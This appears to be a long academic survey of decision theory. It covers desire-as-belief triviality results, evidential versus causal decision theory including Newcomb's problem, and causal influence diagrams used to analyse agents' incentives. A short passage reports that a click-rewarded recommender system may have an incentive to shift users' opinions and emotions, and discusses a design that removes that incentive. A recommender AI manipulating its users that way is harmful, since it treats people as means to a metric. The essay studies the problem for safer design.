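|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate got the job (A) | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.625 |
| Candidate did not | 0.375 | 0 | 0.375 |

P(G) has risen to 0.75, but P(G | A) is 0.375 / 0.625, which is still 0.6. The voter cannot satisfy the thesis both before and after the remark. The same conflict arises with any other numbers, unless the voter is already certain about A or about G. Lewis concluded that we should give up the thesis and keep Bayesian updating.

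*General Dynamic Triviality Theorems* (Russell and Hawthorne, 2015) gives a shorter argument. The colleague's remark rules out only cases in which A is false, so it cannot change the average that makes up Des(A), but the thesis requires Des(A) to rise with P(G). Both can hold only if the bottom right cell was already empty, which means that if it would not be good for the candidate to get the job, the candidate must have got it. Russell and Hawthorne call this the "Pessimistic Conclusion", since it applies to everything that is not good.

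Requiring only that desire and belief be roughly equal does not help either. Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, note that the gap between them can be large. For example, if A and G were independent and each had a probability of 0.1, learning "A or G" would raise P(G) to 0.53 and leave P(G | A) at 0.1.

### Keeping facts and values apart

The colleague's remark comes close to teaching the voter only "A or G". Williams doubts that every proposition is something a person could learn on its own, and perhaps nobody ever learns exactly this one. But the resulting gap between 0.75 and 0.6 seems too large to be explained by whatever else the voter learns from the remark.

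Bradley and List developed a more systematic version of this reply. They describe each possible world by a factual state and an evaluative state, and multiply the probabilities of the two to get the probability of the world, so facts carry no information about values. If A is purely factual and G purely evaluative, the thesis and invariance are consistent, and remain so as long as the agent learns only facts. "A or G" mixes fact and value, so it is not admissible evidence.

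However, most beliefs about what is good are not purely evaluative. Whether it would be good to hire the candidate depends partly on how they treat students, so many complaints should make the voter less confident that hiring them would be good. But in this model, facts cannot change the probability of a purely evaluative proposition. Bradley and List therefore consider the thesis least objectionable when A is a complete description of the facts, since no further fact could then make a difference, but nearly everything people want is less specific than that.

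### Whether learning A changes the value of A

Bradley and Stefánsson reject invariance instead, because it fails on the news-value scale, where anything the agent becomes certain of ends up exactly as desirable as a tautology. Someone who is almost certain that they will survive the day would not be excited to hear that they will. A person might give up a lot to make something true, but would give up nothing for it after learning that it is already true.

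Lewis defended invariance by arguing that a complete possibility includes a hypothesis about what is good, so we can value it by that hypothesis without consulting our own opinions. His example was a world in which pain is the only good and everyone is about to suffer forever. He valued this possibility highly, because the suffering would be good in that world, but gave it negligible credence. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that such a possibility would have to include a claim about its own goodness, and they see no reason for anti-Humeans to accept propositions that refer to themselves in this way.

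This reply helps the thesis less than it seems to. On the scale Schwarz recommends, where outcomes keep their values, invariance holds and Lewis's proof succeeds. On the news-value scale, the thesis also has the strange consequence that a person must be equally confident that each thing they have learned is good, whether it is an earthquake or a peace treaty.

This would make sense if "good" meant something like "better than what I already take for granted". Bradley and Stefánsson accept a consequence of this kind, arguing that a version of the thesis with degrees of goodness is consistent with Bayesian theory only if the content of value propositions changes as the agent learns. The ranking of possible worlds from best to worst can stay fixed, and can even be objective, while the numbers assigned to the worlds change.

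### The causal escape

Byrne and Hájek (1997), in *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory*, suggested that an anti-Humean could adopt a version of causal decision theory. On this theory, the value of A depends on what would happen if A were true, which can differ from what A's truth indicates. Learning A may then change the value of A, so Lewis's proof does not apply. Lewis accepted causal decision theory as an account of which acts to choose, but he thought Jeffrey's formula was the right measure of how desirable things are.

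Williams repairs the proof by replacing learning with supposing. If the voter's actual beliefs became the ones they have on the supposition that A were true, the value of A would not change, because supposing A a second time adds nothing. The thesis therefore implies that G is equally probable with and without the supposition. In one standard formulation of causal decision theory, if an agent already knows what depends causally on what, its probabilities under the supposition are ordinary conditional probabilities, and learning "A or G" breaks the equality just as before. A formulation that uses objective chances fails in much the same way.

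One formulation avoids Lewis's argument by using the probabilities of conditionals such as "if A were true, things would be good". If G is this conditional, supposing A does not change G's probability, and the thesis is consistent.

But an agent who follows this formulation can make terrible choices. Williams imagines a game in which a coin is tossed very many times. If it lands heads every time, the result is hell. Otherwise the player gets two Smarties, and anyone who refuses to play gets one. On some theories of conditionals, including Williams's own, it is simply true that the coin would not land heads every time. An agent using this formulation therefore gives hell no weight and plays for the extra Smartie. A different theory of conditionals might avoid this result, but Williams expects similar problems wherever the weights differ from the chances.

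### Good by whose lights

Lewis's proof also assumes that G is the same proposition before and after the colleague's remark. Hájek and Pettit drop this assumption and let the content of "A is good" depend on the agent's state of mind. After the remark, the old G has a probability of 0.75, but the voter may now use "that would be good" to express a different proposition, whose probability may still be 0.6.

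Lewis foresaw this move and considered it too easy. If "good" can mean anything, we need only find a proposition that happens to have the right probability. Hájek and Pettit answer that "an easy victory is still a victory", and that several serious theories of ethics restrict the meaning. On a subjectivist theory, "A is good" means the speaker approves of A. On one version of consequentialism, an act is right for a person if it has the highest expected goodness according to that person's own beliefs.

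One objection to subjectivism is that two members of the department who argue about the candidate don't contradict each other, since each is reporting their own approval. Hájek and Pettit reply that if both assume their minds work alike, a difference in approval is a sign that one of them has gone wrong, so they still have something to discuss.

A more serious problem is that desires come in degrees, while the beliefs proposed to match them often don't. A voter who knows their own attitudes is certain whether they approve of the candidate and which vote has the highest expected goodness by their own standards. These beliefs have a probability of 0 or 1, whereas a desire can have any strength in between. To match a desire of 0.6, the voter would have to give the corresponding belief about their own attitudes a probability of exactly 0.6. People are sometimes unsure of their attitudes, and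 Russell and Hawthorne use this to raise a general difficulty for proposals of this kind, but nothing makes the uncertainty match the desire.

Hájek and Pettit also concede that their proposal may be consistent with the spirit of Hume's view. When Hume separated desires from beliefs, he probably meant beliefs about features of the world that do not depend on desires, not beliefs about how desires are formed.

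### Whether "A is good" is a separate proposition

Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on ‘Desire as Belief’*, claims that the proof contains a false premise. Let H be the proposition that something good is the case. It is trivially good for H to be true, so according to the thesis H has a desirability of 1 and its negation 0. Averaging over the two gives Des(A) = P(H | A), and the thesis then implies that

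P(G) = P(H | A).

Campbell infers that a credence in G is really a credence conditional on A. If so, learning A cannot change it, and Lewis was wrong to use a table in which A and G are logically independent.

However, any two propositions divide the possibilities into four cells, some of which may be empty. If G is an ordinary proposition, and the voter is uncertain about it in the ordinary way, the table is legitimate. Campbell has then derived another consequence of the thesis that conflicts with it, as we would expect from a thesis that leads to contradiction. Lewis had also proved in 1976 that, outside trivial cases, no proposition has a probability that always matches a given conditional probability. Campbell recognizes this threat, but replies that it would be a different and controversial argument against the thesis.

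The equation Des(A) = P(H | A) is more promising by itself. In the voter's case, if H is true in the top-left cell and false in the top-right cell, the equation gives 0.6 before and after the colleague's remark. It links desire to belief without a separate proposition about the goodness of A.

### From belief to expected goodness

Even without Lewis's proof, the original thesis would be too crude. Bradley and Stefánsson imagine that two friends, Ann and Bob, are about to drown. We are almost certain that it would be good to save Ann, so the thesis gives her rescue a desirability close to 1. Saving both friends seems about twice as desirable, but no probability can be close to 2. If six friends were drowning and each rescue added equally to desirability, saving all six could have a desirability of at most 1, so our confidence that it would be good to save a particular one could be at most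 1/6. The causal version of the thesis has the same problem.

Russell and Hawthorne make the related point that how likely something is to be good differs from how good we should expect it to be. Their example is a box that probably contains socks but might contain a deadly python. If socks are worth 1, the python is worth −1,000 and the chance of a python is 1%, getting the box is 99% likely to be good but has an expected value of about −9.

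Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, therefore proposed that a rational person desires things to the degree that they expect goodness from them:

Des(A) = Σ i × P(the world is good to degree i | A).

Suppose that hiring the disagreeable candidate gives a 60% chance of a world that is good to degree 90 and a 40% chance of one that is good to degree 50, while hiring the affable one is certain to give a world that is good to degree 70. Hiring the disagreeable candidate then has a desirability of 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 50 = 74, so the voter should want it slightly more. Evidence that rules out only cases in which the disagreeable candidate is not hired does not change this figure, so Lewis's proof does not apply. Bradley and Stefánsson show that the equation follows from Jeffrey's formula once we group possible worlds by how good they are.

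Broome's equation is consistent, but it assigns degrees of goodness only to complete worlds. Williams observes that an anti-Humean would naturally want more, such as an account of how the belief that giving money to charity is good can move someone to give. One could replace the conditional probabilities in the equation with the probabilities that A itself is good to each degree. But Lewis extended his proof to this version, and Bradley and Stefánsson can defend it only by letting the content of beliefs about A's goodness shift.

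The standard framework conflicts with even the modest, seemingly obvious principle that someone who learns that A is better than B should desire A more than B. Russell and Hawthorne prove that this principle would prevent A, B and "A is better than B" from all being true. If someone is already certain that they will get both a million dollars and a pleasant lunch, neither is better news than the other, even if they also know that the money is better.

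Ittay Nissan-Rozen proves in *A triviality result for the “Desire by Necessity” thesis* that Broome's own thesis can be true together with three other reasonable conditions only in trivial cases, so its defenders have to reject at least one of the three.

Broome thinks that Humeans and anti-Humeans should both accept the equation, and that they differ over what makes a world good. If people's desires make a world good, the equation is the ordinary expected utility formula with "goodness" in place of "utility", and it is compatible with Humeanism. If goodness is objective, the equation requires all rational people with the same beliefs to want the same things. Lewis did not try to refute this position, though he thought it was "not the right form of anti-Humeanism". Bayesian theory allows a requirement that people with the same beliefs share desires, but gives no reason to accept it, since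 a person who wanted the worst worlds most could have equally coherent probabilities and desirabilities.

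## Whether an agent's own act is evidence or an intervention

However a model represents desires, an agent that chooses between acts also needs a probability for each outcome under each act. If the act is a variable in the model, the agent can calculate this probability by conditioning on the act, as it would on any other evidence, or by treating the act as an intervention, which sets the variable from outside. Evidential decision theory uses P(outcome | act), and causal decision theory uses P(outcome | do(act)).

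### Observing and intervening

The difference already appears in the umbrella example. Suppose the person follows the best policy and takes the umbrella only after a bad forecast. With the act included, the joint distribution is

P(weather) × P(forecast | weather) × P(umbrella | forecast).

A neighbor who sees the person leave with an umbrella can infer that the forecast was bad, so P(rain | umbrella) = 0.77. But if the neighbor hands the person an umbrella without checking the forecast, the umbrella is no evidence of rain. Pearl's do-operator represents this intervention by deleting P(umbrella | forecast), the factor for the variable that someone sets, which removes the arrow from the forecast to the umbrella. The other factors stay the same, so P(rain | do(umbrella)) = 0.3.

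The direction of the arrows matters for interventions. Reversing the arrow between the weather and the forecast made no difference to someone who only observes and predicts. But suppose someone bribes the forecaster to announce rain. The probability of rain stays at 0.3 in the original network but rises to 0.77 in the reversed one, because the reversed network treats the forecast as a cause of the weather.

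The umbrella's owner can ignore this distinction because they have heard the forecast, and given the forecast, their choice carries no further information about the weather. The two probabilities differ when an act and its outcome have a common cause that the agent has not observed.

Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, give the example of a parasite that makes people ill and also attracts them to cats. Someone hands the agent a kitten. Petting it is pleasant, but infected people are more likely to do it. If s is the hidden state (infected or not), a the act and e the outcome, the joint distribution is P(s) × P(a | s) × P(e | s, a). Intervening on the act deletes the middle factor, so the two theories use these probabilities:

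P(e | a) = Σ P(e | s, a) × P(s | a)

P(e | do(a)) = Σ P(e | s, a) × P(s)

Suppose that 20% of people have the parasite, and that 80% of infected people and 20% of uninfected people would pet the kitten. Petting it adds 1 to the agent's utility, and having the parasite subtracts 10.

| | P(parasite given act) | Evidential value | P(parasite given do(act)) | Causal value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pet the kitten | 0.50 | −4 | 0.20 | −1 |
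| Leave it alone | 0.06 | −0.6 | 0.20 | −2 |

An evidential agent leaves the kitten alone, although doing so cannot affect whether the agent is infected. This looks like a mistake, because the agent gives up a pleasure only to avoid bad news.

### Newcomb's problem

Newcomb's problem has the same structure, but the evidential answer is more attractive there. The philosopher Robert Nozick published the problem in 1969 and named it after the physicist William Newcomb. An agent can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) discusses a version in which the predictor has been right 99% of the time.

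| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

If we measure utility in dollars, the evidential values are

one box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

both boxes: 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = 11,000.

The causal graph includes the agent's predisposition to take one box or both. It has arrows from the predisposition to the act and to the prediction, and arrows from the act and the prediction to the money. As *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) explains, the do-operator preserves a correlation between the act and another variable only if the act causes it. Intervening on the act removes the arrow from the predisposition, so the act is no longer evidence about the prediction. If p is the agent's probability that the predictor expected one box, the causal values are

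one box: 1,000,000 × p

both boxes: 1,000,000 × p + 1,000.

Taking both boxes is better by $1,000 whatever p is.

The predictor only has to be right more than 50.05% of the time for taking one box to have the higher evidential value. Everitt and colleagues therefore expect problems of this kind to be fairly common, for example when employers predict whether their employees are trustworthy. In a 2009 survey they cite, 31.4% of 931 philosophers favored taking both boxes and 21.3% favored taking one.

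### The case for each rule

The best argument for taking one box is that people who do so leave with $990,000 on average, while people who take both leave with $11,000. Causal decision theorists reply that the predictor rewards irrationality. Almost everyone who takes one box had a million dollars in front of them before they chose, and would have left with $1,000 more by taking both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* notes that this reply still applies if the predictor is never wrong.

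An agent that knows about the problem before the prediction is made could try to become disposed to take one box. This could cause the predictor to put the million in the box, so causal decision theory supports it. According to the encyclopedia, causal decision theorists can hold that cultivating this disposition is rational but the act it leads to is irrational. This is consistent, but it means that a rational agent may have good reason to make itself act irrationally.

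The best argument for taking both boxes is that their contents are already settled. Whether the opaque box is full or empty, a friend who could see inside it would want the agent to take both, and the agent knows this without asking.

The encyclopedia also reports a 2024 proof by Nielsen that only causal decision theory respects the value of information. Newcomb's problem shows how evidential decision theory can fail to do so. An evidential agent that had looked into the opaque box would take both boxes, because its choice would no longer be evidence about the contents. If the predictor is just as reliable about agents that look, looking has an evidential value of $11,000 and not looking has a value of $990,000. The agent would therefore pay up to $979,000 to avoid a free look. (Functional decision theory, a third option, intervenes on the agent's policy instead of its act, and the agent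 takes one box even after looking.)

Evidential decision theory has the advantage of simplicity, because in Jeffrey's framework an act's evidential value is just its desirability. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* points out that causal decision theorists must therefore say that rational agents sometimes choose an act when a more desirable one is available. Desirability measures only news value, as the example of bribing the forecaster showed, so this consequence is less bad than it sounds.

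Evidential agents also need less knowledge than causal agents. MacDermott and colleagues explain that an evidential agent can estimate the probabilities it needs by watching similar agents face the same problem. A causal agent needs something like an experiment with randomly assigned acts, and in Newcomb's problem the predictor must be unable to foresee the assignments. In such an experiment, people assigned both boxes would get $1,000 more on average than people assigned one box.

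Ellery Eells argued that evidential decision theory, properly applied, leads to the same choices as causal decision theory. Suppose the parasite makes people pet kittens only by giving them an urge to do so. An agent that notices the urge already has all the evidence about the parasite that petting could provide, so petting the kitten is no further evidence of infection. Likewise, an agent that knows the beliefs and desires the predictor relied on learns nothing more about the prediction from its own choice, so it should take both boxes.

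This is a good answer to the kitten example, but it gives up the large payoff that made evidential decision theory attractive in Newcomb's problem. It also requires a lot of self-knowledge. An agent may not know its own beliefs and desires, or how they produce its choices, and the predictor may know more about both than the agent does.

In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment argues that neither causal nor evidential decision theory gets every case right, because Newcomb's problem supports the causal theory and examples from the philosopher Arif Ahmed support the evidential one. He proposes evaluating an act by how likely it is to lead to a good outcome in possible worlds that match the actual one in every fact the decision does not causally affect.

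### One theory of conditional preference

Bolker's theorem gave evidential decision theory a foundation that causal decision theory lacked. Allan Gibbard tried to supply one using Savage's theorem, but that theorem requires constant acts. Brad Armendt used a theorem of Fishburn's, which requires acts that can compensate for anything, including one that would leave a person indifferent between an asteroid wiping out all life in the next five minutes and a thousand years of peace and prosperity.

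James Joyce adapted Bolker's theorem instead, in *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*, a chapter of a 1999 book. His theory starts with a person who can consider X more likely on one supposition than Y is on another, and can also prefer X on one supposition to Y on another. Under any single supposition, these comparisons must satisfy the same conditions as ordinary beliefs and preferences. Further axioms link the suppositions. One requires a completely specified outcome to be equally desirable under every supposition, so supposing something can change beliefs but not basic desires.

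Joyce proved that a person who satisfies these axioms has exactly one set of probabilities under suppositions, and a utility function that is unique in the usual sense. The value of an act A is then

V(A) = Σ P(W supposing A) × U(W),

where the sum runs over complete outcomes W.

The theorem does not specify what kind of supposition this is. If we suppose that the agent *did* take one box and ask what this indicates about the prediction, the probabilities are ordinary conditional ones. The opaque box is then 99% likely to be full, and the formula is that of evidential decision theory. If we instead ask what would happen if the agent *were to* take one box, holding fixed everything the act does not cause, the probability of a full box is still p, and the formula is that of causal decision theory. Joyce concludes that the two theories share an account of value but differ in the epistemic perspective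 from which they evaluate acts.

The theorem is also useful to evidential decision theorists. Joyce's theory allows probabilities on the supposition of an act that the agent is sure not to perform, so the agent can still evaluate that act, which is impossible in Jeffrey's theory. The drawback is that Joyce takes comparisons of likelihood as an independent starting point instead of deriving beliefs from preferences, as Savage did.

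### Causal influence diagrams

In an ordinary influence diagram, an arrow from a decision does not have to represent a cause. We could therefore draw an arrow from the decision in Newcomb's problem to the prediction, give the prediction a 99% chance of matching the decision, and find that the best choice is to take one box.

A causal influence diagram resembles an ordinary influence diagram, except that every arrow must represent a causal influence. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) define such a diagram in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* as a directed graph without cycles, in which every node is a decision, a utility or a chance variable. Adding probability tables and a policy turns the diagram into a causal model that can be used to calculate the effects of interventions.

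This is not enough to answer some questions, such as whether a forecast that was good on a dry day would have been bad if rain had been coming. To answer such questions, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use a structural causal influence model. It consists of a causal influence diagram, a random variable for each node to represent everything the diagram omits, a probability distribution under which these variables are independent, and, for each node except the decision, a function that calculates the node's value from its parents and its random variable.

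For example, the forecaster could roll a ten-sided die. The forecast is bad on rolls of 1 to 8 if it is going to rain, and only on a 1 if it is going to stay dry. This reproduces the usual probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1. After a good forecast on a dry day, the roll must have been between 2 and 10. Seven of these nine rolls would have produced a bad forecast in rain, so the forecast would probably have been bad if it had been going to rain, with a probability of 7/9.

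However, if dry weather produced a bad forecast on a 10 instead of a 1, the answer would be 8/9, even though every probability in the original network would be the same. The statistician Philip Dawid, who first described models of this kind, objected that using them requires people to specify functions they may know nothing about.

### What an agent has reason to observe or control

These diagrams can help people to predict what a system will try to do. In an example from Everitt and colleagues' 2019 paper, a machine learning system recommends how many calories a person should eat in order to be as fit as possible. The best recommendation depends on how active the person is, which the system cannot observe. It sees only a step count from a fitness tracker and an estimate of walking distance that another program calculates from the step count. The arrows are as follows:

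- from physical activity and the tracker's firmware to the step count
- from the step count to the estimated distance
- from the step count and the estimated distance to the recommendation
- from physical activity and the recommendation to fitness.

To test whether a variable is worth observing, we imagine an agent that knows its own decision and everything else it observes. The variable can have value only if observing it could give this agent more information about a utility that the decision affects. Physical activity passes this test, and so does the step count, because it is evidence of activity. The estimated distance fails because the program calculated it from the step count, which the system already has.

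To find out which variables are worth controlling, we first delete the arrows into the decision from observations that failed the test. In this example, we delete the arrow from the estimated distance. A variable can then be worth controlling only if a chain of arrows leads from it to a utility node.

| Variable | Worth observing? | Worth controlling? |
|---|---|---|
| Physical activity | Yes, because it affects fitness | Yes, because it affects fitness |
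| Tracker firmware | Yes, because it helps to interpret the step count | Yes, because better firmware makes the step count more accurate |
| Step count | Yes, as evidence of activity | Yes, but only to make it more accurate |
| Estimated distance | No | No |

Everitt and colleagues proved that these tests are as good as any test that uses only the graph. A variable that passes is worth observing or controlling under some choice of probabilities and utilities, but not necessarily under others. For example, the forecast that was right 60% of the time would pass the test for observation, but it had no value to the umbrella's owner.

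The test for control has a more serious limitation as a guide to behavior. The system would benefit from better firmware, but the diagram gives it no way to change the firmware. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) argues that the earlier definitions overstate an agent's incentives because they include things it cannot feasibly achieve. The 2021 paper therefore adds the "instrumental control incentive", which is possible only for variables on a chain of arrows from the decision to a utility node. In the fitness example, the only such variable is fitness itself.

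Everitt and colleagues apply this to a system that chooses posts for a user and gets a reward for clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, which affect the clicks, so the system may have an incentive to change those opinions. For example, an emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict. A designer could instead reward the system for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences. This would remove the chain of arrows through the user's opinions, but it works only if the model's predictions do not already include the effects of earlier posts on the user.

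The 2019 paper also acknowledges that causal influence diagrams "effectively assume that agents follow causal decision theory". In Newcomb's problem, for example, the diagram cannot have an arrow from the agent's predisposition to its decision, because the agent does not observe the predisposition. It also cannot have an arrow from the decision to the prediction, because the decision does not cause the prediction. The decision and the prediction are therefore independent in the diagram, which makes taking both boxes the best choice.

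The same assumption limits the tests for incentives. The parasite gives an evidential agent a reason not to pet the kitten, but no chain of arrows leads from petting to the parasite, so someone using the diagram to predict the agent's behavior would miss that reason. The tests are therefore reliable only for systems that reason causally, and a designer would have to establish separately that a system does so.

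### Joining decision models together

Large diagrams are hard to solve, so it helps to divide them into parts. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) modifies structural causal influence models to make this possible. The modified models can restrict which acts are available, for example by preventing a consumer from spending more than they have. They can also contain variables with no parents and no probability distribution, which serve as open inputs. Two models can be joined by using variables from one as inputs to the other. Benthall and Lujan call the shared variables a "bridge".

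In the simplest example, a consumer decides how much to spend now and how much to save for later. Savings link the two periods, so we can find the best second-period policy for each level of savings, then use the results to solve the first period. If each period has 1,000 possible policies and there are ten levels of savings, we check 11,000 policies instead of a million combinations.

The method is guaranteed to work if the bridge carries no further information about second-period utilities, given the second-period decisions and what the consumer observes when making them. This condition is weaker than no-forgetting because the consumer may forget anything else about the first period. But if people who spend a lot now become harder to please later, past spending affects later utility directly as well as through savings. Past spending must then be part of the bridge, and the consumer must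 take it into account in the second period.

Benthall and Lujan obtain a structural causal decision process by repeating such a model over time and adding a variable that discounts later utilities. Standard models of decisions under partial information assume that the agent forms its beliefs rationally. In a structural causal decision process, what the agent remembers can be another variable, and the agent may have to decide whether remembering more is worth the effort.

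### Learning causes by acting

All these diagrams assume that the causal structure is known. Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026), in *Unintended Consequences*, consider agents that have to learn it. Such an agent assigns probabilities to several causal models. Each of its acts is an intervention on some variables, after which it observes others and updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule. Utility is one of the variables in every model, so the agent can be wrong about what affects its own utility.

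The results of an act can therefore be evidence about which causal model is correct even when the act is an intervention and so, as in the kitten example, is not evidence about its own causes.

An agent can't use Bayes' rule to update on an observation that all its models rule out, so Halpern and colleagues give it backup beliefs to use instead. One of their examples is a governor in colonial India who offers a bounty for dead cobras. He is certain of a model in which the bounty reduces the number of snakes, and expects a utility of −1 with it and −2 without it. But people start breeding cobras for the money, some of the snakes escape, and his utility is −5. He then adopts a model that includes breeding and withdraws the bounty.

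Acting does not always correct a false model. Halpern and colleagues also imagine a tribe that performs a ritual before dawn every day because its members are certain that the sun would not rise otherwise. The sun rises every day, as they expect, so they never change their minds. This is a "steady state", in which the best act according to the agent's beliefs produces no evidence against those beliefs. Skipping the ritual once would reveal the truth, but the tribe sees no value in trying this because its members are certain of the result.

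When chance also affects the results, an agent may never settle on one action. Suppose an agent can pull one of two levers, each of which actually pays out half the time. The agent considers only two models. In one, the left lever pays out 75% of the time and the right one 50%, and in the other these figures are reversed. If it keeps pulling the right lever, it will see payouts about half the time, become confident that the left lever is better, and switch. The left lever also pays out half the time, so the agent will eventually become confident that the right lever is better and switch back. It will keep switching forever because neither model it considers is true.

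## What separates an agent with interests from a detached observer

A detached observer holds and updates probabilities but has no stake in outcomes and does not act. It might become an agent if the model also included a ranking of outcomes and the observer's own acts, and if its behavior would change when those acts had different effects. In an influence diagram, the modeler represents an agent by labeling one node a decision and another a utility. These labels do not show that a system has interests, because we could draw such a diagram for a person with an umbrella, a thermostat or a rock.

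### Rankings and acts

A belief network with a utility table describes at least a spectator. Someone watching a recording of yesterday's football match may care a great deal who won, but can no longer affect the result. This person has interests, but their ranking of the possible outcomes does not guide any action.

We can also easily attribute a ranking to something that has none. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. We could describe the rock as wanting to stop the water, and its position would fit that description perfectly. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) points out that theorems like Savage's may let us fit beliefs and utilities to a policy that picks acts at random.

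The second candidate is a model that includes the system's own acts and treats them differently from other events. *A Bayesian Rule for Adaptive Control based on Causal Interventions* (2009) describes a controller for an unknown environment. The controller has a model of how to behave in each possible environment and weights these models by Bayes' rule, but treats its own past acts as interventions.

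For example, suppose someone has just moved to a town that is equally likely to be rainy or dry. They would take an umbrella on 90% of days if they knew the town was rainy and on 20% if they knew it was dry. Not knowing which it is, they toss a coin and take the umbrella. If they treated this act as an observation, their credence in a rainy town would rise to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2), or 82%, although they had learned nothing about the town. If they treated it as an intervention, their credence would stay at 50% until they saw the weather.

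An agent that learns from experience needs to distinguish the events it caused from other events, but this ability does not give it interests. A program that prints random numbers could keep equally good records of which events it caused.

### Agents as systems that adapt

Kenton and colleagues propose that agents are systems that would change their policy if their actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose a different price if it knew its customers had become more price-sensitive. A rock in a pipe would not change its size if the pipe were wider.

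To make this testable, Kenton and colleagues add a second node for each variable in a causal model to represent its mechanism, which is how the variable depends on its parents. For a chance variable, the mechanism is its probability table, and for a decision it is the policy. An experimenter changes one mechanism, holds all but one of the others fixed, and checks whether that one responds. If it does, an arrow connects the two mechanisms.

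In their smallest example, a mouse in the middle of three squares can go left or right. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time and on the left otherwise. Ice makes the mouse slip in the wrong direction 25% of the time. Going right therefore gives it a 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70% chance of cheese.

| Experiment | Chance of cheese going right | Chance going left | Better direction |
|---|---|---|---|
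| No change | 70% | 30% | Right |
| Cheese on the right only 10% of the time | 30% | 70% | Left |
| Mouse slips 75% of the time | 30% | 70% | Left |
| Mouse gets cheese half the time wherever it ends up | 50% | 50% | Neither |

If the mouse learns about these changes over repeated trials and switches direction, its policy depends on both the ice and the location of the cheese. To find out which the mouse cares about for its own sake, the experimenter disconnects the cheese from the mouse's position, as in the last row. The mouse then has no reason to respond to further changes in the ice, so the mouse's position mattered only as a means to the cheese. The cheese is a utility because the mouse responds to it even though it leads to nothing else in the model. The direction is a decision because the mouse would stop adapting it if it no longer affected anything.

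The same procedure finds no agent in a chain where X causes Y and Y causes Z. No mechanism responds to any other, so the result is an ordinary causal belief network.

A thermostat is a harder case. Levine imagines wiring its output to an air conditioner instead of a heater. When the room gets cold, the thermostat turns on the air conditioner and never corrects the mistake, so it fails the test. But designers who knew about the air conditioner would have built a different thermostat, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. They treat machine learning the same way. Training adapts to the environment, but the policy it produces usually doesn't. A fixed policy could still pass the test by itself if it received information about the change and responded well, as a person can.

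This definition has an advantage over fitting a utility function to what a system does, because it depends on what the system would do in other circumstances. It can also reveal incentives that an influence diagram omits. Suppose designers reward a post-recommendation system for clicks predicted by a model trained on past users. Kenton and colleagues' test shows that the system's policy responds to how posts change people's opinions, even though the original diagram showed no incentive to change them.

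The results depend on which variables the experimenter includes. If the model leaves out the cheese but includes the mouse's position, the procedure labels the position a utility. The procedure also needs strong assumptions to guarantee a correct diagram, including that agents choose optimally after every change and that the experimenter can set every mechanism at will. When a person and a robot share the same utility, the procedure merges them into one agent.

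### What a robust agent has to know

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved a result about how much an agent must know about how the world works to adapt well to changes. They measure an agent's performance by its regret, the gap between the expected utility of its policy and that of the best available policy. They test the agent under local interventions, which set a variable to a fixed value, change its value according to some rule, or hide an observation from the agent. An experimenter may also choose between interventions at random, with known probabilities.

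If the agent has no regret under any of these interventions, its policies determine the causal graph and all the probabilities for the variables that affect its utility. If its regret is small, they determine an approximate model, with errors that grow in proportion to the regret.

The umbrella example shows how this works. Suppose an experimenter can control the weather. With probability q they leave it alone, and with probability 1 − q they make it dry. The person knows q but hears no forecast, and does not learn whether the experimenter has intervened. The probability of rain is then q × P(rain), and with our utilities the umbrella is worth taking when this is above 2/9. A person who chooses well will take it when q is 1, leave it when q is 0, and switch at some point in between. If we see them switch at q = 0.741, then

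P(rain) = (2/9) / 0.741 = 0.3.

We can also find out which way the causal arrow points in the person's network. Suppose the experimenter openly bribes the forecaster to announce rain and repeats the test. The bribe does not affect the weather, so the person should still switch at 0.741. Someone who relied on the reversed network, where the bribe raises the probability of rain to 0.77, would switch at 0.287. An observer could use either network, but an agent needs the one with the correct causal direction to choose well in this experiment.

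Richens and Everitt repeat this procedure for each variable, starting with those that affect utility directly and working back through their causes. Each switching point gives an equation with one unknown. An agent with some regret may switch slightly too early or too late, which makes the answers approximate and can hide weak causal links.

The theorem relies on several assumptions:

- The experimenter knows the agent's utility function, which is where the threshold of 2/9 came from.
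- The agent's decision affects its utility directly, but does not change any other variable that its utility depends on.
- The best policy depends on the probabilities in the environment.
- The model includes every common cause of its variables.
- The agent does well under every mixture of local interventions.
- The probabilities and utilities are not finely tuned to hide a variable, for example one that changes how widely another varies but not its average effect on utility.

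The agent is also told which intervention is in force, but this makes its task easier, so an agent that did as well without being told would need at least as much knowledge. Requiring good performance under every mixture is a much stronger assumption. Richens and Everitt compare their agent to a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have had an unfamiliar treatment, and who must make good decisions there without trial and error. A real doctor can do this for some treatments but not for every conceivable one. Richens and Everitt expect agents with a narrower range to reveal only part of the model.

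The assumption that decisions do not affect the environment excludes most of what we normally call acting. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) credits Ceriscioli and Mohan with extending the theorem in 2025 to sequences of decisions that do affect it. Richens and colleagues' 2025 result also allows this, but tests agents with new goals instead of new environments. Their agent receives a goal made up of at most n steps, and succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. Its policy then determines the probability P of each transition between states to within

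√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

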